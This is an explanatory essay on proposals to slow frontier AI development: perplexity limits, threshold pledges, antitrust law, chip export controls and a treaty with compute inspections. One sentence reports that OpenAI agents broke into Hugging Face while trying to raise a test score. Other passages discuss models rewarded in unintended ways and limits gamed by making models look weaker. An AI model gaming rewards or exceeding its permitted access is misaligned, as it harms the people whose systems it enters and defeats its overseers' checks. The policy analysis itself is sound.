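Suppose a text has three fragments, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this average, so it is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely fragments. A better model that gave each correct fragment a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For n fragments the formula is

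perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Researchers usually report its natural logarithm, called the loss, which would be 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's own losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The first two columns below use the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other columns are derived from them.

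| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Future models that Pachocki expects to have new "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Under Pachocki's plan, companies might agree not to go below a loss of 0.70, for example, until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

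Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mainly put this intelligence to use. A limit on perplexity would also account for better training methods, which a limit on computing power alone would not. If a company found a way to train the same model with half as many chips, it could build a stronger one without exceeding its chip limit, but the stronger model's lower perplexity would still show the improvement.

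### Anthropic's objections

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss figures too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But he argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

Perplexity doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost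 three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have prevented very little of OpenAI's progress in that time.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity, using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. A limit would therefore have left about half of the improvement in place, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed-weight models, and he expects that a limit could slow progress by half at most.

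Kaplan warns that companies held back in pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". His worry is reasonable, because a model that learns by earning rewards may earn them in ways its developers did not intend. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to raise their score on a test.

Companies could also cheat by making their models look weaker than they are. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any fragment containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, even though it may be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company might find a subtler one.

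A simpler problem is that each company measures loss on its own private code. If the limit were 0.70, a model that scored 0.75 on one company's untidy code and 0.68 on another's would be allowed at the first company and forbidden at the second. An outside evaluator could fix this by testing every model on the same secret text. Models also divide text into fragments differently, but Ivanov's calculation corrects for that, so this problem looks solvable.

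Perplexity would work better as one of several limits than as the only one. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements, and Kaplan treats the drawbacks as problems a complete system would have to make up for. According to The Rupture Brief, Pachocki said "we must establish a stopping point" in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 7 December. The two companies seem to agree more on the need for a limit than on how to measure it.

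### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

Companies could also promise to slow down only after an agreed number of them had signed the pledge. This conditional commitment would let a company sign early without the risk of slowing down alone.

Suppose five companies are considering a six-month delay. Each company that delays makes AI safer, which is worth 2 points to each of the five. The company that delays loses 1 point. It also loses customers worth 1 point to each competitor that carries on, and that competitor gains the point.

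| Companies that delay | Result for each that delays | Result for each that carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 9 | – |

All five companies would gain by delaying together. But without a threshold, each company gets 3 more points by carrying on, whatever the others do. If two others delay, for example, it gets 6 by carrying on and 3 by joining them. So nobody delays, and everyone gets 0.

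Now suppose the pledge takes effect once four of the five companies sign, and the fifth stays out. The four members get 6 each and the outsider gets 12. The members may resent this, but none gains by openly leaving. If one left, the pledge would no longer bind the remaining three, and everyone would be back at 0.

But if one of the four pretended to delay and secretly carried on, the others would remain bound and the cheat would get 9 instead of 6. So the threshold gives members a reason to stay only if they can detect a breach.

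If the pledge required all five signatures, the fifth company could no longer profit from staying out. It would get 9 points by signing and 0 by refusing. But if it didn't care about the safety benefit, it would lose a point by signing and could block the agreement for everyone, much as a single EU member can block the renewal of sanctions. Anthropic's promise to delay if all its competitors are careful has the same weakness.

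With a threshold of four, the members could compensate the fifth company for joining. It would lose 3 points by signing, while the others would gain 3 each, or 12 in total. Slightly more than three-quarters of a point from each member would therefore be enough. The compensation could be computing power, for instance.

Researchers could also use a threshold. An engineer who refuses alone to work on automated AI research may lose their job, but a few hundred senior researchers acting together would be hard to replace. A high threshold might be difficult to reach, though. If the pledge took effect only when half the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed, it would need about 13,100 signatures, 12 times as many as the July statement received from those companies' employees on its first evening. The July signers also did not promise to stop work, which would have put their jobs at risk.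 A threshold that counted only senior researchers would be more realistic.

### Competition law

Competition law normally protects customers from competing companies that agree to hold back products. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and other countries have similar laws. Mowshowitz quotes Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, as writing that a coordinated slowdown would raise "a host of eg antitrust issues".

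Two older American antitrust cases show the legal risk. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the major carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. The alleged conspiracy concerned a technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI companies would be delaying one they consider dangerous. The second case is more awkward for AI companies because it involved a safety argument. A society of professional engineers had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that competitors could not justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

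A law like the one Amodei proposes would avoid most of the difficulty, because companies would be obeying Congress instead of making a private agreement. American courts also generally protect competitors that jointly ask the government for a law, so the July statement itself carries little legal risk.

Each company could also adopt a limit by itself, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's suggestion. A company may lawfully delay its own model, but if executives first discussed the limit in private and then all announced the same one, a court might infer an agreement. The terms that would make members most confident in one another are also the most likely to break the law. A threshold pledge would be legally riskier than separate limits because each company would openly make its promise depend on its competitors' promises, and paying a competitor to delay a product would be riskier still.

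Companies that want a private agreement could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. A letter could be quicker than waiting for Congress, but it would not stop private lawsuits or prevent a later administration from challenging the plan. An antitrust exemption passed by Congress would give firmer protection. Congress could limit it to safety agreements and have an outside body check that companies did not use them to fix prices.

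### Whether the plans protect the leaders

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. He meant that a company was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

How much the plans would protect the leading companies depends on their terms. A capability limit stops the leader first and lets others catch up. If the limit is a loss of 0.70, and the leader has reached it while a rival is still at 0.80, the rival can keep improving its pretraining while the leader waits. A compulsory 90-day wait between models is better for the leader, because every company has to wait and the leader keeps its place. Audits and evaluators also cost a small developer a larger share of its income.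 The charge of capture is therefore stronger against parts of Amodei's plan than against OpenAI's, although OpenAI has not said where its limit would be.

Bores suspects the companies of saying one thing in public and lobbying for another. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. This counts somewhat against the theory that big companies want heavy rules to burden small competitors, and better supports the view that OpenAI prefers rules it can help write.

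Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded more bluntly to the July statement: "It is their company. They could just stop." The reply is that a company that stops alone hurts itself and may achieve little, as in the five-company example. But Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training alone in 2026 and survived. They can reasonably say that a long slowdown requires an agreement, but the lack of one is a weaker excuse for not pausing for a few weeks.

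### Developers outside the deal

The other main objection is that someone else will build what the members refuse to build. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Some developers, many of them Chinese, also publish their models' weights, so anyone can copy and run them, and neither the developer nor a government can take them back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that such models are closing the gap with the leading American ones.

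American companies, as well as Chinese ones, might stay out of an agreement. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed a letter in favour of open weights days before the July statement. According to The Next Web, Meta's chief scientist signed the statement on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A voluntary agreement could bind Meta only with Zuckerberg's consent, which an American law would not need.

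A short delay is easier to defend than a long one. If Chinese developers are six months behind, one 90-day wait would use about half of the American lead. Two would use nearly all of it, unless the Chinese developers also slowed down or depended on copying American models. A capability limit with no end date could last longer, since members would have to wait until their safeguards were ready.

Amodei proposes combining slower development at home with export controls and talks with Beijing. He shares Bessent's fear of falling behind, and writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He welcomed the White House's decision to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline does not slow development in either country. Some experts told Nolan that the United States and China would need something closer to nuclear arms control, with limits on both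 countries and a way to check compliance.

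## Agreements between states to limit chips, compute and deployment

Nuclear arms control limits the weapons that each country builds for itself. By early December 2026, the United States and China had not agreed to similar limits on their own AI training. Instead, the main restraint between states is that the United States and some of its allies refuse to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them.

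Refusing to sell chips to a state works like a sanction on a target that has promised nothing. If rival states instead agreed to limit their own AI training, each would give up something it wants on the condition that the other did the same, and neither would keep the agreement for long without a way to check on the other.

### CoCom and the Toshiba sale

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom eventually had 17 members. It had no treaty and no penalties of its own, so each member enforced the lists through its own export laws. A government that wanted to allow a listed sale needed the others' unanimous consent, and members used this escape clause often. In the 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member,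 but it opposed most exceptions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, got round the lists by telling Japanese officials that the milling machines it was selling to the Soviet Union were a simpler model. The machines, sold for about $17 million, could shape ship propellers very precisely. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. A smoother propeller makes a submarine harder to hear. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

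CoCom learned of the sale in 1985 from an employee of a trading company that had helped arrange it. Japan at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials and began a criminal investigation only in 1987, under American pressure. A Japanese court later fined the company ¥2 million, or about $16,000. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and stopped the US government from buying from their parent companies.

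CoCom therefore depended on a whistleblower to detect the breach and on the United States to punish it by restricting access to the American market. That can work against a company that wants American customers, but nobody could have punished the United States that way. CoCom disbanded in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's exports, so the United States has had to organise the controls on AI chips separately.

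### Chip-making machines

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. American companies make only some of that equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon, and Japanese companies make other essential tools. If the United States had been the only country to restrict sales, Chinese factories could have bought more from Dutch and Japanese companies.

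The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began controlling exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring export licences for some of ASML's older but still advanced machines in September. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target.

In the meantime, Chinese chipmakers' share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, partly because ASML was filling older orders. The delay made the pledge cheaper for the Netherlands, much as a side payment would have, but it also gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up.

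The Netherlands and Japan did not leave the agreement when the target offered them more business, unlike Argentina in the grain embargo of 1980. Both governments had security concerns of their own. They also had less to gain by leaving, because the United States could have blocked many of the sales itself on the grounds that ASML's machines contain American technology.

### China's rare earths

China found a way to put acute pressure on the lead country. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and wind turbines. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks carmakers were running short of magnets, and Ford briefly closed a factory.

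That same month the United States had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier American limits. Three months later the Trump administration reversed the decision, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a deal over rare-earth magnets.

In October 2025 China announced much broader restrictions, which would have covered some foreign products containing small amounts of its rare earths. Three weeks later China and the United States agreed on a truce. China suspended the new restrictions for a year, and in return the United States suspended, also for a year, a rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted ones.

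That December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. An escape clause is supposed to penalize the member that uses it, but the United States collected a fee for relaxing its own refusal to sell. The Netherlands and Japan, which had restricted their own companies at the United States' request, received none of the money.

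Rare earths may not explain all these decisions. Nvidia had lobbied to keep selling, arguing that Chinese developers would otherwise learn to do without American technology. The suspension of the blacklist rule is the clearest case of giving in, because it was part of an explicit exchange.

China then bought very little. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reports that the licensed chips were still not selling in September 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November even though it had American approval. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, explains that Beijing regards American chips as a weakness the United States could exploit at any time, and would rather accept less capable chips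 from Huawei and other local suppliers for a while. He argues that export controls only help the Chinese government's push for self-sufficiency.

He may be right about how that push gained strength. But if China now turns down chips it is allowed to buy, lifting the remaining controls would probably not stop the push. How much the refusal to sell still achieves depends on how soon Chinese companies can make a good substitute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks they are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

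### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers can also get restricted chips illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is between 750,000 and a million chips if each needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The second estimate may cover several years, so the two do not necessarily conflict.

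Until recently, a Chinese company could also legally rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to stop this with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Overseas data centres now need a licence to supply "significant volumes" of computing power from these chips to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Existing suppliers have 90 days to get one or stop serving those companies. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on, though American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

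The United States did not need those five countries' agreement. The office warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to buy chips, a broader version of what Congress did to Toshiba. The cost to others is already large, with SemiAnalysis counting $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

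The United States, the lead country, was divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote its rule. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes disagreements within the administration over foreign chip sales. It also reports that American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024 over suspected diversion.

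The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China had already condemned it and promised countermeasures, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). China can put the same pressure on the United States again. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, noted that a deadline for the minerals deal was approaching. CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026) reports that the United States won only a short extension of the wider trade truce in September. The truce's future now seems to depend on a meeting in Miami in mid-December.

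### A treaty to forestall superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until it can be done safely, which might take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

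The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Developers had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

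Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper threshold. A thousand hidden chips would reach the upper one in 12 days.

The proposal also bans some research. Better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to produce it. If AI doubled the speed of this research, the same reduction would take about two years. The proposal describes the research ban as regrettable but as the only way to make a limit on computation last.

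They acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would lose benefits from better AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections might leak secrets, companies and investors would lose money, and governments could abuse their power to monitor chips and track researchers. The authors think this last danger is smaller than that of one company or government controlling a superintelligence.

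Penalties would begin with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. These penalties are more believable against a small state than against the two leaders, the United States and China. At first, only those two would sit on the council that governs the agreement, so they could relax the rules together, and neither would answer to a stronger power. If one broke the agreement, the other's main threat would be to resume its own training.

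Part of the plan may also be out of date. The plan was to halt progress before AI could automate AI research, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. That would require "more invasive measures". Anthropic has since told investors that it has reached its own threshold for automated research, so a treaty negotiated now would probably need those measures from the start.

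### What inspectors could check

To verify an agreement, governments would first find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, data on electricity use, intelligence and whistleblower tips. They could also demand inspections of suspicious sites. New chips are easier to track because only a few factories can make them. Owners would then have to move any large group of chips to a monitored site.

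Inspectors would have to do more than count chips, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. At first, they would need continuing physical access to tell which the chips were doing. Tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might later do much of this monitoring and reduce the number of visits, but these devices are still at an early stage, and a chip's owner could refuse to install the software they need.

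Inspectors would also check that approved training used only methods on an agreed list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done banned research. Investigators could interview the researchers, since Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

| What a government might hide | What could reveal it | What inspectors could miss |
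|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips in a data centre | Construction, purchases, about 150 megawatts of power | Little, if they can enter the site |
| 1,000 chips in an ordinary building | Sales records, a whistleblower | Power use equal to only about 1,200 American homes |
| Banned training at a declared site | Physical access, devices on the chips | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| Better training methods | Interviews, unfamiliar methods in approved work | An idea that a few researchers keep to themselves |

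A small hidden site is hard to find, but a large secret programme might need many of them. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of finding each site in a year. A government with one site would probably avoid detection that year. If it had 20 sites and each search were independent, inspectors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Better training methods make detection less likely because they reduce the number of sites a government needs.

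Smugglers may have brought hundreds of thousands of American-designed chips into China despite American controls, which suggests that existing chips would be difficult to find. But a private firm could estimate their number without entering a Chinese data centre. Inspectors with a legal right to enter would learn much more, if both governments let them in.

### What governments have promised about deployment

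Governments have promised much less about AI that companies already sell or use. On 9 November 2026, France persuaded a group of governments and companies to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a copy published the next day, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral and omit the United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI.

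The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". None of these commitments is a promise to refuse anything, so a developer could build a working shutdown mechanism and never use it, however dangerous its model became. The French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

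The Dutch version and the French one, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word. The signatories named no body to monitor them and no penalty for breaking their promises. Their most useful promise may be to share warnings about serious incidents, which is easy to keep and could help even the companies and governments that did not join.

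### Autonomous weapons

Twelve days later, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to develop rules within two years for weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human control. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the final agreement left the question open. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) describes negotiators arguing overnight about a handful of words, after Russian objections had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

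The talks on autonomous weapons take place under a weapons convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule. Some observers want to negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Several of the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons would probably also stay out of a faster treaty.

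In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave formal notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. All five are close to Russia, while most of the remaining members are not. This was an open release, which the treaty allows after six months' notice, by members that now had much more to lose, on balance, by refusing mines. A ban on autonomous weapons would face similar pressure, since a country short of soldiers would have the most reason to leave.

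### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that by mid-November the two countries had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

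After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". This was closer to a joint refusal pledge. In 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi had made the narrower statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent did not define "major" or mention any way to check compliance. An outsider watching a drone strike can't tell whether a person approved it. Still, the two countries that would matter most in a compute treaty have accepted a limit on their own use of AI, at least in principle. The United States did so the same week it opposed binding rules in Geneva, so it may be more willing to make a loose promise to one powerful rival than a legally binding one to all countries.

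Trump and Xi reached no comparable agreement on chips or training. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

### Who would lose most, and what might keep them in

When countries refuse to sell chips, the cost falls on those with the most sales to lose. The Netherlands gave up part of ASML's Chinese business, and data-centre operators in Malaysia or Singapore may now lose Chinese tenants. When the target retaliates, the cost can fall on any industry, even one that had nothing to do with chip controls, as it did on American carmakers in 2025.

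A shared stockpile of rare earths would have made it easier for the United States to hold out against Chinese pressure, just as backups help a city refuse a ransom. After China cut off Japan's supply in 2010 during a dispute over islands, Japan built up reserves, found other suppliers and helped finance an Australian producer. Members of a chip coalition could agree to share rare earths with any member China targeted.

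The United States would probably lose the most under a treaty that limited AI training, since it has the leading developers and the most valuable chip designers. China would also give up future models, but it would no longer have to fear the United States pulling further ahead. Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the chips and their memory, could lose orders. A country with no frontier developer would give up very little.

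Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join. Chipmakers would keep some of their customers because people could still run existing models, and payments could cover part of the remaining losses. If the limits cost chip-making countries $20 billion a year, for example, that would be about 0.03% of the combined output of the United States, China, the European Union and Japan.

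No sum of that kind would compensate the United States for giving up its lead. China could offer to accept the same limit, allow inspections to verify it, and guarantee a reliable supply of rare earths. The United States could offer to relax its chip controls for monitored data centres. The two kinds of restraint conflict at present, because the United States is using its chips to stay ahead of the country whose cooperation it would need. Under the proposed treaty, the two countries would instead apply export controls together against countries that stayed out.

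The United States could send chips to China in stages, with each shipment following a successful round of inspections. If China expelled the inspectors, the United States would have lost one shipment's worth of advantage and could stop. The proposal would also start small, with measures to build confidence, but it ties the stages to growing political support instead of to chip deliveries.

### Whether restraint by a few hands the lead to others

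Bessent told CNBC that American companies must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the same difficulty as developers see it, with every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. Danny Sawyer, a Google employee who signed the developers' July statement, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

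Scher and colleagues accept much of this argument. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. They treat this as a reason for a global agreement, whereas Bessent treats it as a reason to keep going.

Who is right depends partly on how dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is. Suppose it values having the only superintelligence at 100 and losing control of it at minus 1,000. If it thinks the chance of losing control is 5%, secretly building superintelligence is worth 45 on average (95 minus 50). At 10%, the average is minus 10 (90 minus 100), so a government that was sure its rival had stopped would stop too.

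If the government expects its rival to go ahead, and puts the harm of losing the race at another 100, then standing aside carries the same 10% risk of disaster plus a 90% chance of losing the race, for a total of minus 190. Building first is still worth minus 10. Even a government that fears superintelligence will therefore race if it expects its rival to. This makes Bessent's argument strong against stopping alone but much weaker against a limit that both sides can check. At a 5% risk of disaster, though, each government would still be tempted to cheat, and the treaty would depend on inspectors and penalties.

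If the United States and China agreed to limits, other countries could take the lead only if they could get the most advanced chips. Making these chips depends on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese tools and materials, and factories concentrated in Taiwan. If those places joined the agreement, a country outside it would first have to build its own supply chain, which China has spent years and enormous sums trying to do. The agreement could start without some countries, but it could hardly work without Taiwan or the Netherlands, which gives both a strong claim to compensation. Controlling the supply chain would restrain outsiders less as better training methods reduced the number of chips needed for a dangerous model.
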